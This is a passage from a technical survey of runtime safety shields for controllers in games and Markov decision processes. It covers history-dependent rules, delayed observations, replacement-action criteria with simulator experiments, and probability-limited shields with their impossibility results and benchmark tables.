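If the agent in the corridor may move at most one position between its turns, the shield has to block L everywhere, because L followed by a push would move it two. Seven of the nine safe actions remain. If the agent's speed may also change by at most 1 from one turn to the next, it has no winning position. Once a push has moved it down, R breaks the speed rule if no push follows, because the speed jumps from −1 to +1, and S lets the next push carry it further down. If it has just climbed, it has to keep playing R until a push stops it or it reaches position 4, where a push changes its speed from +1 to −1.

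The standard way to handle such rules is to treat the last k + 1 positions as a single state and solve an ordinary safety game. Cano and colleagues show that the shield needs to store only k positions, since the possible next position completes the sequence. They also prove that fewer are not always enough. In their example, the environment reveals a bit, the agent crosses k − 1 identical cells, and the agent must then repeat the bit. A shield that stores only the last k − 1 positions no longer has a record of the bit, so it cannot determine which answer is right.

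With |S| positions and |A| actions, the computation takes time O(|S|ᵏ⁺¹ · |A|). For 100 positions, the factor |S|ᵏ⁺¹ is 10,000 for a speed limit (k = 1), a million for an acceleration limit (k = 2) and 100 million for a jerk limit (k = 3). Physical systems usually take less time because they cannot jump from every position to every other. If each position has at most B successors and B predecessors, the time falls to O(|S| · Bᵏ · |A|).

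Cano and colleagues save more time by solving the rules in order. If a sequence of positions already loses under the speed limit, every longer sequence that ends with it also loses once the acceleration limit is added, so the program can discard those longer sequences early. They tested three methods on ten versions of a simulated car on a grid, with a time limit of 60 seconds. The standard method ran out of time on four versions, storing only k positions ran out on two, and solving the rules in order ran out on one. On a 40 × 40 grid with limits up to jerk, the three methods took 39.7, 1.9 and 1.4 seconds, respectively. Solving in order helps when the lower limits eliminate many sequences. On two versions where the early rounds eliminated none, it was slightly slower than solving all the rules at once.

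The shields with more rules were generally more cautious. In simulations of a car approaching a wall or an obstacle, adding rules made the cars drive slower, turn more gently and take longer to finish. Each shield is maximally permissive for its own rules, so the slowdown comes from the rules themselves.

### Goals that must eventually be met

A delivery robot should not drop a parcel, and it should eventually deliver it. Shields have trouble enforcing the second requirement because, at any moment, the robot may still deliver the parcel later. Könighofer and colleagues observe that a shield that intervenes only when necessary would wait forever to enforce delivery.

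Cano Córdoba shows that such a goal may have no minimal shield. Any limit on waiting can be raised, which also rules out a maximally permissive strategy for these goals. A minimal shield never interferes with a correct agent, but whenever a correct shield stops waiting, it overrides some agent that would have met the goal one turn later.

Safety corrections can prevent a controller from reaching goals it would otherwise have met. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, an arbiter wrongly grants two resources at once whenever it receives a request. The shield always corrects this by granting only the second, so the system never grants the first, although the arbiter alone would have granted both repeatedly. Könighofer and colleagues therefore extend their construction to guarantee that the corrected system meets all of its eventual goals, but only if the controller alone would have met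 them.

Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the STARs*, build shields that do create it. They use strategy templates, whose rules can require the agent to keep taking some action without fixing when. The agent has to choose its actions at random, and the shield adjusts the probabilities:

- It sets the probability of an unsafe action to zero.
- It lowers the probability of an action that the agent may take only finitely often, by an amount that grows each time the agent takes it.
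- It raises the probability of a required action, by an amount that grows each time the agent passes up the opportunity.

An enforcement parameter γ controls the size of these adjustments. The shield then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, drops any action whose probability is at most a threshold θ, and rescales again.

Suppose the agent in the corridor has to keep visiting position 2 but prefers to stay high. At position 3, it plays L, S and R with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Let γ = 0.1 and θ = 0.05. After c visits to position 3 without playing L, the shield raises the weight of L to 0.1 + 0.1c. The probability of L is then 0.4 after five such visits and 0.7 after twenty. After 110 visits, the probabilities of S and R are both at most θ, so the agent must play L. The count then starts again from zero.

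This shield begins to change the probabilities after the first missed opportunity, even if the agent would have played L soon anyway. Some needless interference of this kind is unavoidable, by Cano Córdoba's argument. A small γ makes the interference milder but lets the agent wait longer. The designer can also change γ while the system is running, for example to send a robot quickly to a safe zone after an alarm. Anand and colleagues prove that if the agent can get from any part of the winning region to any other, a small enough γ brings the shielded agent's expected reward as close as desired to the best reward possible without a shield. The condition matters because it ensures that a detour to the goal does no permanent damage.

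In a test with a simulated lunar lander, the agent had learned to land safely but not at any particular place. The researchers put the landing pad at a random position and built a shield to guide the lander there. They modeled the lander on a two-dimensional grid where each command moves it exactly one cell. With a suitable γ, the lander landed quickly and safely on the pad in 87% of 200 runs. The lander's actual dynamics have eight dimensions and often differ from the grid model, so this shield offers no guarantee, even of safety.

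## Choosing the replacement action: expected robustness under delay, from 2018

When a shield has several safe replacement actions, a natural rule is to play the one that leaves the agent farthest from danger. This rule is easy to apply if the shield has the agent's current position, but sensors and networks delay that information. By the time a car's computer receives the position of a pedestrian at the kerb, the pedestrian may already have stepped into the road. The shield then needs an action that is safe wherever the pedestrian may be by now, and a way to compare safe actions whose results are uncertain.

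### Acting on old information

*What's to Come is Still Unsure?* (Chen, Fränzle and colleagues, 2018) added delay to safety games. The graph and the unsafe states stay the same, but the agent must base each action on an observation that is a fixed number of moves old. The delay may arise between the sensors and the controller or between the controller and the motors, but only the total matters. Chen and colleagues count it in single moves, so a delay of two is one full round, in which the agent and the environment each move once.

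An action is pending if the agent has chosen it but has not yet seen its result. Suppose the agent in the corridor observes its position one round late and last saw itself at 3. Its present position depends on the pending action and on whether the environment pushed. It may play only actions that are safe in every position it could be in.

| Last seen | Pending action | Possible positions now | Allowed next actions |
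|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | L | 1, 2 | R |
| 3 | S | 2, 3 | S, R |
| 3 | R | 3, 4 | L, S, R |

An agent that forgot its pending action would have to allow for all four positions, so it could only play R. In the corridor, forgetting limits the agent's choices, but in other games it prevents the agent from winning. Chen and colleagues give an example with three rooms and two actions, a and b. From room 1, a leads to room 2 and b leads to room 3. In room 2 only a is safe, and the environment then moves the agent to room 1 or 3. In room 3 only b is safe, and the environment then moves the agent to room 1 or 2.

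With a delay of one round, an agent that last saw room 2 is now in room 1 or 3, and b is safe in both. If it last saw room 3, a is safe wherever it could be now. But an agent that last saw room 1 is now in room 2 if it played a and in room 3 if it played b, and these rooms require different actions. An agent that remembers its pending action can repeat it. An agent without this memory cannot win, although winning without delay requires no memory.

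### Building the strategy one round at a time

A designer could make the queue of pending actions part of the state and run the ordinary deletion procedure. With |A| actions and a delay of k rounds, this multiplies the number of states by |A|ᵏ. Chen and colleagues avoid building most of this larger graph by increasing the delay step by step. Let σₖ(s, p₁…pₖ) be the set of allowed actions when the agent last saw state s and the actions p₁ to pₖ are pending, oldest first. Without delay, σ₀ is the maximally permissive strategy. In full rounds, each later strategy comes from the one before:

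σₖ(s, p₁p₂…pₖ) = ⋂ σₖ₋₁(s′, p₂…pₖ)

The intersection runs over every state s′ that the agent can reach from s after p₁ and one environment move. For example, if the agent last saw position 3 and has played S twice since, then σ₂(3, SS) = σ₁(2, S) ∩ σ₁(3, S) = {R} ∩ {S, R} = {R}.

An action that is safe in every state where the agent could be now may still lead to a later turn at which no single action is safe in all the possible states, so the intersection is empty. The algorithm removes the choices that lead to an empty intersection and works backwards until no more appear. Before moving on to a longer delay, it also discards every state from which the agent cannot win under the current one. This is valid because an agent that can win under a longer delay can also win under a shorter one, by waiting before it uses each observation.

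The method depends on starting from the maximally permissive strategy, because the extra actions it allows make it possible to cope with delay. Suppose the designer had kept only S at position 2 and L at position 3. Both choices are safe without delay, but an agent that might be at either position would have no action allowed at both. The strategy the method produces is in turn maximally permissive for the delayed game, and Cano Córdoba extends his minimal-interference theorem to shields built from it.

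The worst-case running time is still exponential in the delay, but Chen, Fränzle and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision and delays are the parents of failure*, report much shorter running times in practice. They tested a game in which a robot has to avoid a child and two obstacles in a room of 4 × 4 cells. The robot can win with a delay of up to two single moves but not three. Establishing this took 0.25 seconds with the step-by-step algorithm and almost 18 minutes with the full queue. In a 7 × 7 room with a child who moves only left or down, the competition-winning solver SafetySynth took 1.2 seconds without delay, and the step-by-step algorithm took 3.6 seconds. With a delay of five moves, SafetySynth took 37 minutes and the step-by-step algorithm took 33 seconds.

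Real networks also deliver messages in the wrong order or lose them. Chen and colleagues assume that every message carries a timestamp and that none arrives later than some maximum delay. They prove that the agent can then win if and only if it can win when every message has the maximum delay. The agent stores messages that arrive early until they reach the maximum age. The result extends to lost messages if the number of consecutive losses is limited. At each turn, the controller also computes actions for the next few turns, and the system uses these actions if no new observation arrives.

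### Two criteria for the replacement

Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, build post-shields from the delayed strategy. To choose the replacement action, they propose two ways to rate the states to which an action can lead:

dist(s) = the length of the shortest path from s to an unsafe state

tol(s) = the largest delay, up to a chosen cutoff, under which the agent can stay safe from s

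The first is the distance to danger and the second is the delay tolerance. The paper calls them the robustness value and the controllability value. Since the shield does not know the current state, it averages the rating over all the states that are possible after an action a. If F(a) is the set of these states and v is either dist or tol, the shield plays the allowed action with the highest value of

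E(a) = (1/|F(a)|) · Σ v(s′), summed over the states s′ in F(a)

With distance as the rating, this average is the expected robustness of the action.

In the corridor, the distance to danger in single moves equals the agent's position. From position 3, for example, the shortest path to the pit is L, a push and another L. Suppose the agent last saw position 3, S is pending, and the agent now proposes L. The agent is at 2 or 3, so the shield must replace L with S or R. After R and the environment's move, the agent will be at 2, 3 or 4, an average distance of 3. After S and the environment's move, it will be at 1, 2 or 3, an average of 2, so the shield plays R.

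Delay tolerance does not distinguish between S and R here. An agent that always plays R does not need to know its position, so it can stay safe from all four positions under any delay. Every position is therefore rated at the cutoff.

Distance also takes much less computation. A single breadth-first search backwards from the unsafe states finds it for every state, in time proportional to the size of the graph. Computing delay tolerance requires solving the delayed game for every delay up to the cutoff, and the work grows exponentially with the cutoff. However, Cano Córdoba and colleagues expect delay tolerance to reduce interventions caused by delay, and distance to reduce those with other causes.

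### An average, not a forecast

The safety game contains no probabilities, although the word "expected" suggests a probability estimate. The formula above weights every possible state equally, however unlikely it is. In his thesis, Cano Córdoba counts a state once for every path that leads to it, which amounts to assuming that all paths of the same length are equally likely. He suggests replacing this assumption with a better model of the environment where one exists.

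The average distance can differ considerably depending on how the possible positions are weighted. Suppose the delay is two rounds, the agent last saw position 4, two S actions are pending and the shield is considering R. The agent could end up at 2, 3 or 4. Counting each position once gives an average distance of 3. Counting paths gives 3.25, because one path leads to 2, four to 3 and three to 4. The agent will be at 4 if the environment never pushes and at 2 if it always does.

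The average also depends on how the designer describes the states. In the earlier choice between S and R, suppose the designer adds a lamp that the environment may switch on for one turn when it does not push. The lamp has no effect on safety, but it splits some of the possible states in two and raises the average for R from 3 to 3.2. The shield still chooses R in the corridor, because R never leaves the agent lower than S would. Such a detail could change the shield's choice in a game where two actions have similar averages.

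### Tests in a driving simulator

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested their shields in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, after modifying its standard autopilot to drive recklessly. In the first scenario, the car and another vehicle approach a crossing without traffic lights. The game's state includes each car's distance from the crossing, up to 100 metres, and its speed, up to 20 metres per second. Every half second, each car accelerates, brakes or coasts. The model is designed to overestimate acceleration and underestimate braking, and it counts any state in which the two cars are equally far from the crossing as a collision.

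The shields prevented collisions in every situation tested. When there was no delay, they braked continuously until the danger had passed. With longer delays, they intervened earlier and for longer, and often switched on and off because the worst case they guarded against did not occur.

In the second scenario, pedestrians near a crosswalk could move one metre in any direction every half second. The car was unsafe if it drove faster than two metres per second within five metres of a pedestrian who was closer to the crosswalk. Longer delays again made the shield brake earlier. Because positions and speeds were rounded, the game occasionally reached a state with no allowed action, for which the shield's behaviour is undefined, but the car never broke the safety rule. Computing the shields took at most 1.5 seconds without delay, but with a delay of three steps it took 167 seconds for the crossing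 and 119 seconds for the crosswalk.

These tests show that shields for delayed games can work with a realistic simulator, but they are weak evidence for the distance criterion. The paper describes the shields as maximising distance but does not compare them with other ways of choosing a replacement. Cano Córdoba adds that the shields at the crossing always chose the most cautious safe action, with braking first, then coasting, then accelerating. A designer could specify this order without computing any distances.

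### Treasure hunting on a grid

Cano Córdoba and colleagues compared the two criteria directly in a simpler experiment, running 100 plays of 2,000 steps for each setting. A robot collects treasures on a grid with four dead ends while a child chases it, partly at random. The child moves one cell at a time and the robot up to three, and the shield has to prevent collisions. The thesis adds a pre-shield, which lets the robot choose among the safe actions itself. The table gives the averages per play.

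| Delay in rounds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions, distance criterion | 90.9 | 107.5 | 114.1 | 122.0 |
| Interventions, delay criterion | 85.0 | 95.9 | 106.9 | 122.7 |
| Interventions, pre-shield | 117.4 | 150.4 | 160.1 | 182.2 |
| Treasures, distance criterion | 42.5 | 34.3 | 31.5 | 26.8 |
| Treasures, delay criterion | 41.3 | 33.9 | 31.8 | 27.5 |
| Treasures, pre-shield | 50.1 | 36.0 | 34.6 | 30.2 |

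Delay affects the robot's score far more than the choice of criterion does. Under either criterion, the robot scores about a third less with a delay of three rounds than with no delay, because the shield has to keep it farther from where it last saw the child. Scores under the two criteria never differ by more than 1.2 treasures. Cano Córdoba and colleagues found that both criteria lead to the same replacement action in most states, so the difference in scores comes only from the few states where the replacements differ.

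The delay criterion needed 6% to 11% fewer interventions at delays of zero to two rounds, and slightly more at three. The published averages don't include a measure of how much individual plays vary, so it is unclear whether these differences are due to chance. If interventions were independent events, the difference between two averages of 100 plays would have a standard error of about 1.4, and the gap of 11.6 at a delay of one round would be very unlikely to be due to chance. But a child who corners the robot probably triggers many interventions in a row. If the number per play had a standard deviation of 40, the same gap would be only about two standard errors. The differences in score are too small to mean much even if the events were independent.

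The pattern does not fit the reasons for having two criteria either. Without delay, distance needed more interventions than delay tolerance, although it should have done best because no intervention could be due to delay. Delay tolerance lost its advantage at the longest delay, where it should have been most useful.

The cutoff may explain the second result. Cano Córdoba and colleagues report a cutoff of three rounds for their timing measurements. If they also used it here, the delay criterion could not distinguish between allowed actions at a delay of three rounds. At that delay, every state the agent can visit under a winning strategy must have a delay tolerance of at least three, because the agent has to act on its observation of that state three rounds later. A cutoff of three would give all these states the same rating, so the replacement would depend on how the program breaks ties.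 At a delay of two rounds, the only possible ratings would be two and three. A higher cutoff would test the criterion more fairly but require more computation.

With the pre-shield, the robot chose its own safe actions and collected more treasures than when the shield chose replacements (50.1 against 42.5 without delay), but it also needed more interventions. This comparison does not show that either criterion is better than picking a safe action at random, because the robot chooses actions to collect treasure. A shield with random replacements would have been a more informative baseline.

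### Neither rating bounds the other

The two criteria usually agree, but Cano Córdoba proves that maximising the one that is easier to compute guarantees nothing about the harder one, and vice versa.

A state can be right next to danger and still tolerate any delay. In one example, the environment has only one possible move in every state, so an agent that remembers its own actions can work out exactly where it is, however old its last observation is. Position 1 in the corridor is another case. Its distance is 1, but an agent that keeps playing R from there stays safe under any delay.

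A state can also be arbitrarily far from danger and still not tolerate a delay of even one round. Cano Córdoba proves this by repeatedly extending a graph in which the environment makes a hidden choice, and the action that is safe after one choice is fatal after the other. A simpler example adapts a guessing game described by Chen and colleagues. In each round the environment calls heads or tails, and the agent has to repeat the call. The agent starts with n lives and loses one for each wrong answer, so danger is at least n moves away. Without delay, the agent never makes a mistake. With a delay of one round, it has to answer before it observes the call, so every answer may be wrong and no strategy guarantees survival, however large n is.

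In this game the environment has no winning strategy either, because it does not see the pending answer and the agent might guess correctly every time. In an ordinary safety game, one player can always force a win.

The criteria can also select different actions in less extreme cases. In one of Cano Córdoba's examples, a robot must avoid two cells on a 7 × 9 grid, and the robot and the environment take turns moving it. The delay is one round, the robot was last seen next to an unsafe cell, and a move up is pending. The shield may play up or left. Ranking by distance selects up, while ranking by delay tolerance selects left, which has an average of 2.85 against 2.81 for up.

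One inequality relates the two ratings for agents that remember only their last m actions. According to Cano Córdoba, if such an agent can stay safe from a state under a delay of k rounds, the state's distance, counted in agent turns, is at least k − m + 1. With full memory, m equals k, so the distance only has to be at least 1, which is true of every winning state. With less memory, the inequality applies to the strategies that his algorithm computes, which must be safe whatever the forgotten actions were. An agent that always plays R in the corridor needs no memory under any delay, but the algorithm rejects position 1 for an agent without memory because the forgotten action could have been L.

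### Where distance misleads

The shortest path to an unsafe state assumes that both players head for danger. The environment may do so, but the shield blocks the agent's last step. For example, suppose the corridor has a side room where the environment cannot push the agent, with a hole in one corner. An agent in this room can fall into the hole in one move, so its distance is 1, but it can also stay there safely forever. By distance alone, position 2 in the corridor is safer, even though a single push there moves an agent that stayed put to the last position before the pit.

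Distance makes more sense as protection against faults that replace the agent's action with the worst one available. If the agent could leave the winning region within j of its own turns, j such faults in a row can be enough for it to lose, so its fault tolerance is at most j − 1. In the corridor with the reversed motor, the tolerance is exactly j − 1. In other games it can be lower, because the environment may be able to bring the agent close to danger without any fault.

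Averaging can also hide a dangerous outcome. Suppose one replacement leaves the agent at a distance of either 1 or 9, and another always leaves it at 4. The shield plays the first because its average is higher, 5 against 4, and the agent may end up one mistake away from disaster. A designer who cares most about unexpected faults would rather compare the smallest possible distances, which are 1 and 4. This also fits the worst-case reasoning in the rest of the safety game. In the corridor, both rules choose R, since the smallest distance is 2 after R and 1 after S.

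### Results from 2025

In the thesis, Cano Córdoba redefines distance to count only the agent's turns and to measure to the nearest state outside the winning region instead of the nearest unsafe state. The second change is an improvement because an agent that has left the winning region may already be unable to avoid danger. For positions 1 to 4 in the corridor, the new distances are 1, 1, 2 and 2. The shield in the earlier example still plays R, which has an average over paths of 1.75, compared with 1.25 for S. The new definition is coarser, and it does not remove the problems with cooperation and averaging.

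He also names the main obstacles to using these shields in real cars. The shields require a model without probabilities. They can be too cautious, and delay makes them more cautious. If the real world behaves differently from the model, the car may reach a state for which the shield has no precomputed action.

*On the Existence of Reactive Strategies Resilient to Delay* (Fränzle, Kröger and colleagues, 2025) proves that every safety game has a decisive delay, meaning that if the agent can win under this delay, it can win under any. The designer therefore never has to check a longer one. This result confirms a conjecture by Chen and colleagues. The decisive delay can be exponential in the size of the game, so computing exact delay tolerances by trying one delay after another can be impractical, and a cutoff of three may be far too low to distinguish between states that tolerate long delays.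 Deciding whether the agent wins under every delay is PSPACE-complete. The exact complexity of deciding whether it wins under one given delay is still open.

Fränzle and colleagues also consider agents that choose at random. In the guessing game with a single life and a single call, no fixed answer is certain to be right when the call is hidden, but an agent that tosses a coin survives with probability 1/2 whatever the environment calls. For every rational number between 0 and 1, they construct a delayed game in which that number is the agent's best guaranteed probability of winning.

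## Safety with probabilities, 2014 to 2026

An agent that relies on random choices to stay safe cannot be guaranteed never to fail, so its designer has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Even where perfect safety is possible, a designer may accept a small risk to give the agent more freedom. Since 2014, researchers have studied permissive strategies and shields that limit the probability of becoming unsafe instead of ruling it out. With such a limit, the designer loses the single largest safe strategy that every safety game has.

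### From never to rarely

In a Markov decision process (MDP), the agent's action determines the probability of every possible next state, and a stochastic game adds an opponent who owns some of the states. In both models, a threshold ν replaces the absolute ban on unsafe states:

Pr(the play ever reaches an unsafe state) ≤ ν

A strategy is safe if it meets this limit. If there is an opponent, the strategy must meet it whatever the opponent does. Setting ν = 0 gives the ordinary safety game, because the agent must then avoid every action that leaves any chance of an unsafe state.

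Suppose the environment in the corridor pushes the agent with probability 0.01 on each turn. The safety game forbids L and S at position 1 and L at position 2. L at position 1 still always leads to the pit, but the other two moves now each lead there with probability 0.01. With ν = 0.03, the agent can take this risk three times, for a total probability of 1 − 0.99³ ≈ 0.0297, but not a fourth time, which would raise the total to about 0.039. Whether S is acceptable at position 1 therefore depends on how many risks the agent has already taken, whereas in the safety game it depends only on the position.

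### Permissive controllers for stochastic games

*Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015), a longer version of a 2014 conference paper, extends multi-strategies to stochastic games. In the paper, a multi-strategy is sound if every strategy that plays only allowed actions meets the requirement, whatever the environment does.

They consider only memoryless multi-strategies. In the corridor, a memoryless multi-strategy that allows S at position 1 lets the agent repeat S there until it falls. Allowing L at position 2 has the same problem, because the agent can return to position 2 and repeat it. The most permissive multi-strategy for ν = 0.03 therefore allows the same nine actions as for ν = 0. To use the 3%, the designer has to add a count of past risks to the game's states.

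As in games without chance, forbidding an action incurs a penalty. The static penalty is the sum of the penalties for forbidden actions over all states. The dynamic penalty is the worst-case expected total along the play, so a restriction in a state that the play rarely reaches adds little to it.

A multi-strategy may also choose its set of allowed actions at random, which can lower the penalty. Suppose action a₁ earns a reward of 1, a₂ earns nothing, and forbidding a₂ has a penalty of 1. If the expected reward must be at least 0.5, a deterministic multi-strategy has to forbid a₂, whereas a randomised one can forbid it with probability 0.5, which reduces the expected penalty to 0.5. Even an agent that plays a₂ whenever it is allowed then earns 0.5 on average.

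With static penalties, however, there may be no best randomised multi-strategy. Suppose the agent can wait in a loop but must eventually leave. Forbidding the loop with any positive probability is enough to ensure that it leaves, so the penalty can be as close to zero as the designer likes, but at exactly zero the agent could wait forever.

Deciding whether a sound multi-strategy exists with a penalty of at most c is NP-hard for both kinds of penalty, with or without randomisation. The problem is in NP for deterministic multi-strategies and in PSPACE for randomised ones.

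Dräger and colleagues solve it in practice with integer programming, which optimises a quantity under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. The variable y(s, a) is 1 if the multi-strategy allows action a in state s, and 0 if not. The variable x(s) is a lower bound on the reward the agent will collect from s. They scale the rewards so that every x(s) is below 1, and impose this constraint for each of the agent's actions:

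x(s) ≤ r(s, a) + Σ P(t | s, a) · x(t) + (1 − y(s, a))

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward and the sum runs over the possible next states t. If the multi-strategy allows action a, the last bracket is zero and x(s) cannot exceed what a yields. If it forbids a, the right-hand side is at least 1 and the constraint has no effect. Further constraints require at least one allowed action in every state and a large enough x at the initial state. Others exclude false solutions in which the agent could cycle forever without earning any reward. The solver minimises the total penalty. The probability of reaching a goal is a special case, with a reward of 1 on arrival.

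This encoding does not work for randomised multi-strategies, because it would have to multiply two unknowns. Dräger and colleagues therefore restrict the probabilities to multiples of 1/M for some whole number M. They prove that a multi-strategy never needs to randomise between more than two sets in any state, which keeps the enlarged game manageable.

The table compares the time needed to find one optimal strategy with the time needed to find the best deterministic multi-strategy, using whichever of two solvers was faster overall.

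| Case study | Requirement | States | One strategy | Multi-strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placing services on cloud machines | success with probability ≥ 0.999 | 34,953 | 0.10 s | 4.7 s |
| Choosing data sources for a phone app | limit on expected response time | 23,137 | 0.93 s | 47.6 s |
| Sharing a local power grid | deviation with probability ≤ 0.01 | 62,245 | 0.04 s | 12.3 s |
| Investing in a hostile market | 90% of the best expected profit | 21,593 | 2.2 s | 209 s |
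| Forming teams of agents | success with probability ≥ 0.9999 | 96,666 | 0.83 s | 3.8 s |

In the power-grid study, the requirement limits how likely a household is to selfishly ignore a rule that spreads out electricity use. Tightening this limit from 0.1 to 0.01 reduced freedom, raising the smallest possible penalty from 52 to 186. The investor loses much less freedom. After buying shares immediately, the investor can choose freely and still expect 90% of the maximum profit.

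Randomisation lowered the penalty from 1.01 to 0.903 in the smallest version of the phone app. In a sensor network, it lowered the penalty from 2 to 0.38 with M = 100, where a larger M allows finer probabilities. With M = 200, the solver reached only 1.9 within its five-minute limit. That setting includes every probability available with M = 100, but the larger optimisation problem was harder to solve.

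### Risks that are tolerable one at a time

A shield that checks each action against a risk threshold avoids this optimisation. Let V(s) be the lowest risk the agent can achieve from state s, and let Q(s, a) be the risk if it plays action a in s and acts as safely as possible afterwards. A shield with an absolute threshold blocks action a when Q(s, a) is above a fixed number. A shield with a relative threshold compares Q(s, a) with V(s), for example by blocking action a when Q(s, a) is more than twice V(s).

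*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows why neither kind guarantees the intended limit on total risk. In its example, the agent chooses twice in a row between a harmless action and one that leads to an unsafe state with probability 0.1. A final step then has a risk of 0.1 whatever the agent did. The total risk should be at most 0.2.

- If the agent takes only one of the two optional risks, the total is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.
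- If it takes both, the total is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.271.

At each choice, Q is 0.19 for the risky action and V is 0.1. An absolute threshold of 0.2 allows the risky action both times, and so does the rule against more than doubling the risk. Q is the risk if the agent plays safely from the next step on, but the shield does not make it do so.

In the corridor, an absolute threshold of 0.03 allows S at position 1 on every turn, because each S adds a risk of only 0.01. An agent that keeps playing S has about a 63% chance of falling within 100 turns, and it eventually falls with probability 1. The relative threshold is too strict here, because the lowest achievable risk in the corridor is zero and twice zero is zero, so the shield blocks every action with any risk. Heck and colleagues also test an additive version, which limits the difference between Q and V instead of their ratio. This version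 can allow some risk when the lowest achievable risk is zero, but it still does not limit the total risk.

### Why no shield can have both guarantees

In a safety game, a shield can keep every agent safe without changing the actions of an agent that is already safe. Heck and colleagues prove that this is not always possible with a probability limit. For every threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is a small MDP without loops in which no shield has both properties.

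For ν = 0.5, the counterexample amounts to a coin toss that sends the agent to room A or room B. Each room has a harmless action and a fatal one. An agent that would play the fatal action in only one room has a risk of 0.5 and is safe, while an agent that would play it in both has a risk of 1.

Suppose a shield has both properties, and put it around the agent that is reckless in both rooms. There are two cases:

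1. The shield changes the fatal action in room A. It must then do the same to an agent that is reckless only in A, because the two agents have behaved identically up to that point. But that agent is safe, so the shield has interfered with a safe strategy.
2. The shield leaves the fatal action in room A alone. To keep the total risk at 0.5, it must change the fatal action in room B. It then does the same to an agent that is reckless only in B, which is also safe.

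The same argument works for any other threshold. Let x be the smaller of ν/2 and (1 − ν)/2. The first step leads to an unsafe state with probability ν − x, to lasting safety with probability 1 − ν − x, and to each room with probability x. Being reckless in one room brings the total risk to ν, and in both rooms to ν + x.

Better memory does not help the shield, because the theorem covers even shields that record the whole history, including the exact probabilities with which the agent chose its actions. Safety also depends on the agent's plan for the room it did not enter, which the history does not record. This problem does not arise at ν = 0, because every branch must then be safe by itself, so the agent cannot offset risk in one branch with caution in another.

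The corridor has the same problem at ν = 0.03. Suppose the agent starts at position 3 and plays S. One strategy jumps into the pit if a push follows and otherwise takes no risks, for a total risk of 0.01. Another takes no risks after a push and otherwise takes three risks of 0.01, for a total of about 0.029. Both are safe, but an agent that jumps after a push and otherwise takes the three risks is unsafe, with a total risk of about 0.039. A shield that stops this agent must interfere with at least one of the two safe strategies.

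The first of these strategies also casts doubt on the requirement that a shield never interfere with a safe strategy. Few designers would want a shield to let the agent jump into the pit, even if the push that triggers the jump is rare. A limit on the total probability of failure allows the jump because it depends only on how often the agent fails, not on whether the failure was avoidable.

### Shields with weaker guarantees

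Heck and colleagues construct two shields that each keep one guarantee in full and weaken the other. The optimistic shield adds up the avoidable risk along the current history:

risk so far = Σ Pr(hₖ) · (Q(sₖ, aₖ) − V(sₖ))

Here sₖ and aₖ are the state and action at step k, and Pr(hₖ) is the probability of the history up to that step. The shield allows an action as long as the sum stays within ν − V(s₀), where s₀ is the initial state. This rule never changes a safe strategy, but it treats every branch the play did not take as if the agent would have acted as safely as possible there. In the two-room example, it allows the fatal action in both rooms, since the action adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to the sum in either one. It guarantees only that the agent's choices on the current path could belong to some safe strategy.

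The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent takes as much risk as possible on every other branch, and it permits risky actions only once the agent has been cautious enough to make up for that. It keeps every agent safe, and it does not interfere with an agent whose choices so far rule out every unsafe strategy. In the two-room example, it blocks both fatal actions.

Blocking both is stricter than necessary, because a shield could safely allow one of them. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if it cannot allow any further strategy without becoming unsafe. The two-room example has a saturated shield for every p between 0 and 1. It allows the fatal action with probability up to p in room A and up to 1 − p in room B, so the total risk is at most 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5. A saturated shield always exists, but there are usually many and none is the largest. The designer must choose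 among them, as with the press behind the gate, where two supervisors were each as permissive as possible. Penalties like those of Dräger and colleagues are one way to choose.

No known algorithm computes a saturated shield in general, but a designer can approach such a shield incrementally. The program starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions and goes through a log of the agent's behaviour. For each choice in the log, it computes the highest risk of any strategy that the shield would allow with that choice added. It adds the choice if this risk is at most ν. The order of the log matters, because an early choice can use up the risk allowance that a more useful later choice would need.

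The program can also extend the shield while the agent is running, as long as it waits until the end of each episode. If it instead updated the shield just before each action, starting from the strictest shield in every run, it would calculate that allowing the fatal action is safe in room A, and likewise in room B. Each run visits only one room, so the reckless agent could take the fatal action in every run.

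Heck and colleagues tested their shields on a small grid with slippery cells and a pit, two drone-delivery tasks and a power-management problem. Zero risk is achievable in all four. The table gives the share of actions allowed for a greedy agent that ignores safety, with a threshold of 0.2. The resulting risk is in brackets.

| Model | Risk without a shield | Zero-risk shield | Additive threshold | Built while running | Built from a log | From a log, memoryless |
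|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a pit | 0.125 | 2.0% (0) | 73.5% (0.125) | 93.6% (0.125) | 96.8% (0.125) | 73.5% (0.125) |
| Power management | 0.479 | 77.1% (0) | 100% (0.479) | 87.0% (0.062) | 90.8% (0.097) | 92.4% (0.155) |
| Drone, small map | 0.240 | 20.7% (0) | 100% (0.240) | 53.8% (0.160) | 65.6% (0.200) | 23.9% (0.054) |
| Drone, large map | 0.912 | 16.0% (0) | 91.5% (0.139) | 73.3% (0.197) | 74.3% (0.200) | 16.0% (0) |

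Accepting some risk gives the agent much more freedom in three of the four models. On the grid, a zero-risk shield blocks 98% of the greedy agent's actions, even though the agent's risk is already below the threshold. The additive threshold exceeds the limit in two models, where it never intervenes. On the large drone map, however, it allows more actions than the shields with a guarantee, at a lower risk. A designer can find such a setting by testing, but another agent could still exceed the limit with the same shield.

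The shield built from a log had an advantage in its test, because the log contained a million steps by the same agent that the shield then had to control. A different agent would often produce histories that are not in the log, and the shield would allow it only the safest actions there. On the small drone map, this shield allowed 72.2% of the actions of an agent that acted at random, the same as the zero-risk shield, while the memoryless version allowed 81.2%. This is probably because a random agent rarely repeats a whole history but often returns to the same state.

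The optimistic shield had no advantage over the additive threshold in these tests, and the pessimistic shield allowed the same actions as the zero-risk shield. All the shields were fast enough for many uses, with the slowest handling about 700 decisions per second. None needed more than 500 MB of extra memory.

### When the probabilities are estimates

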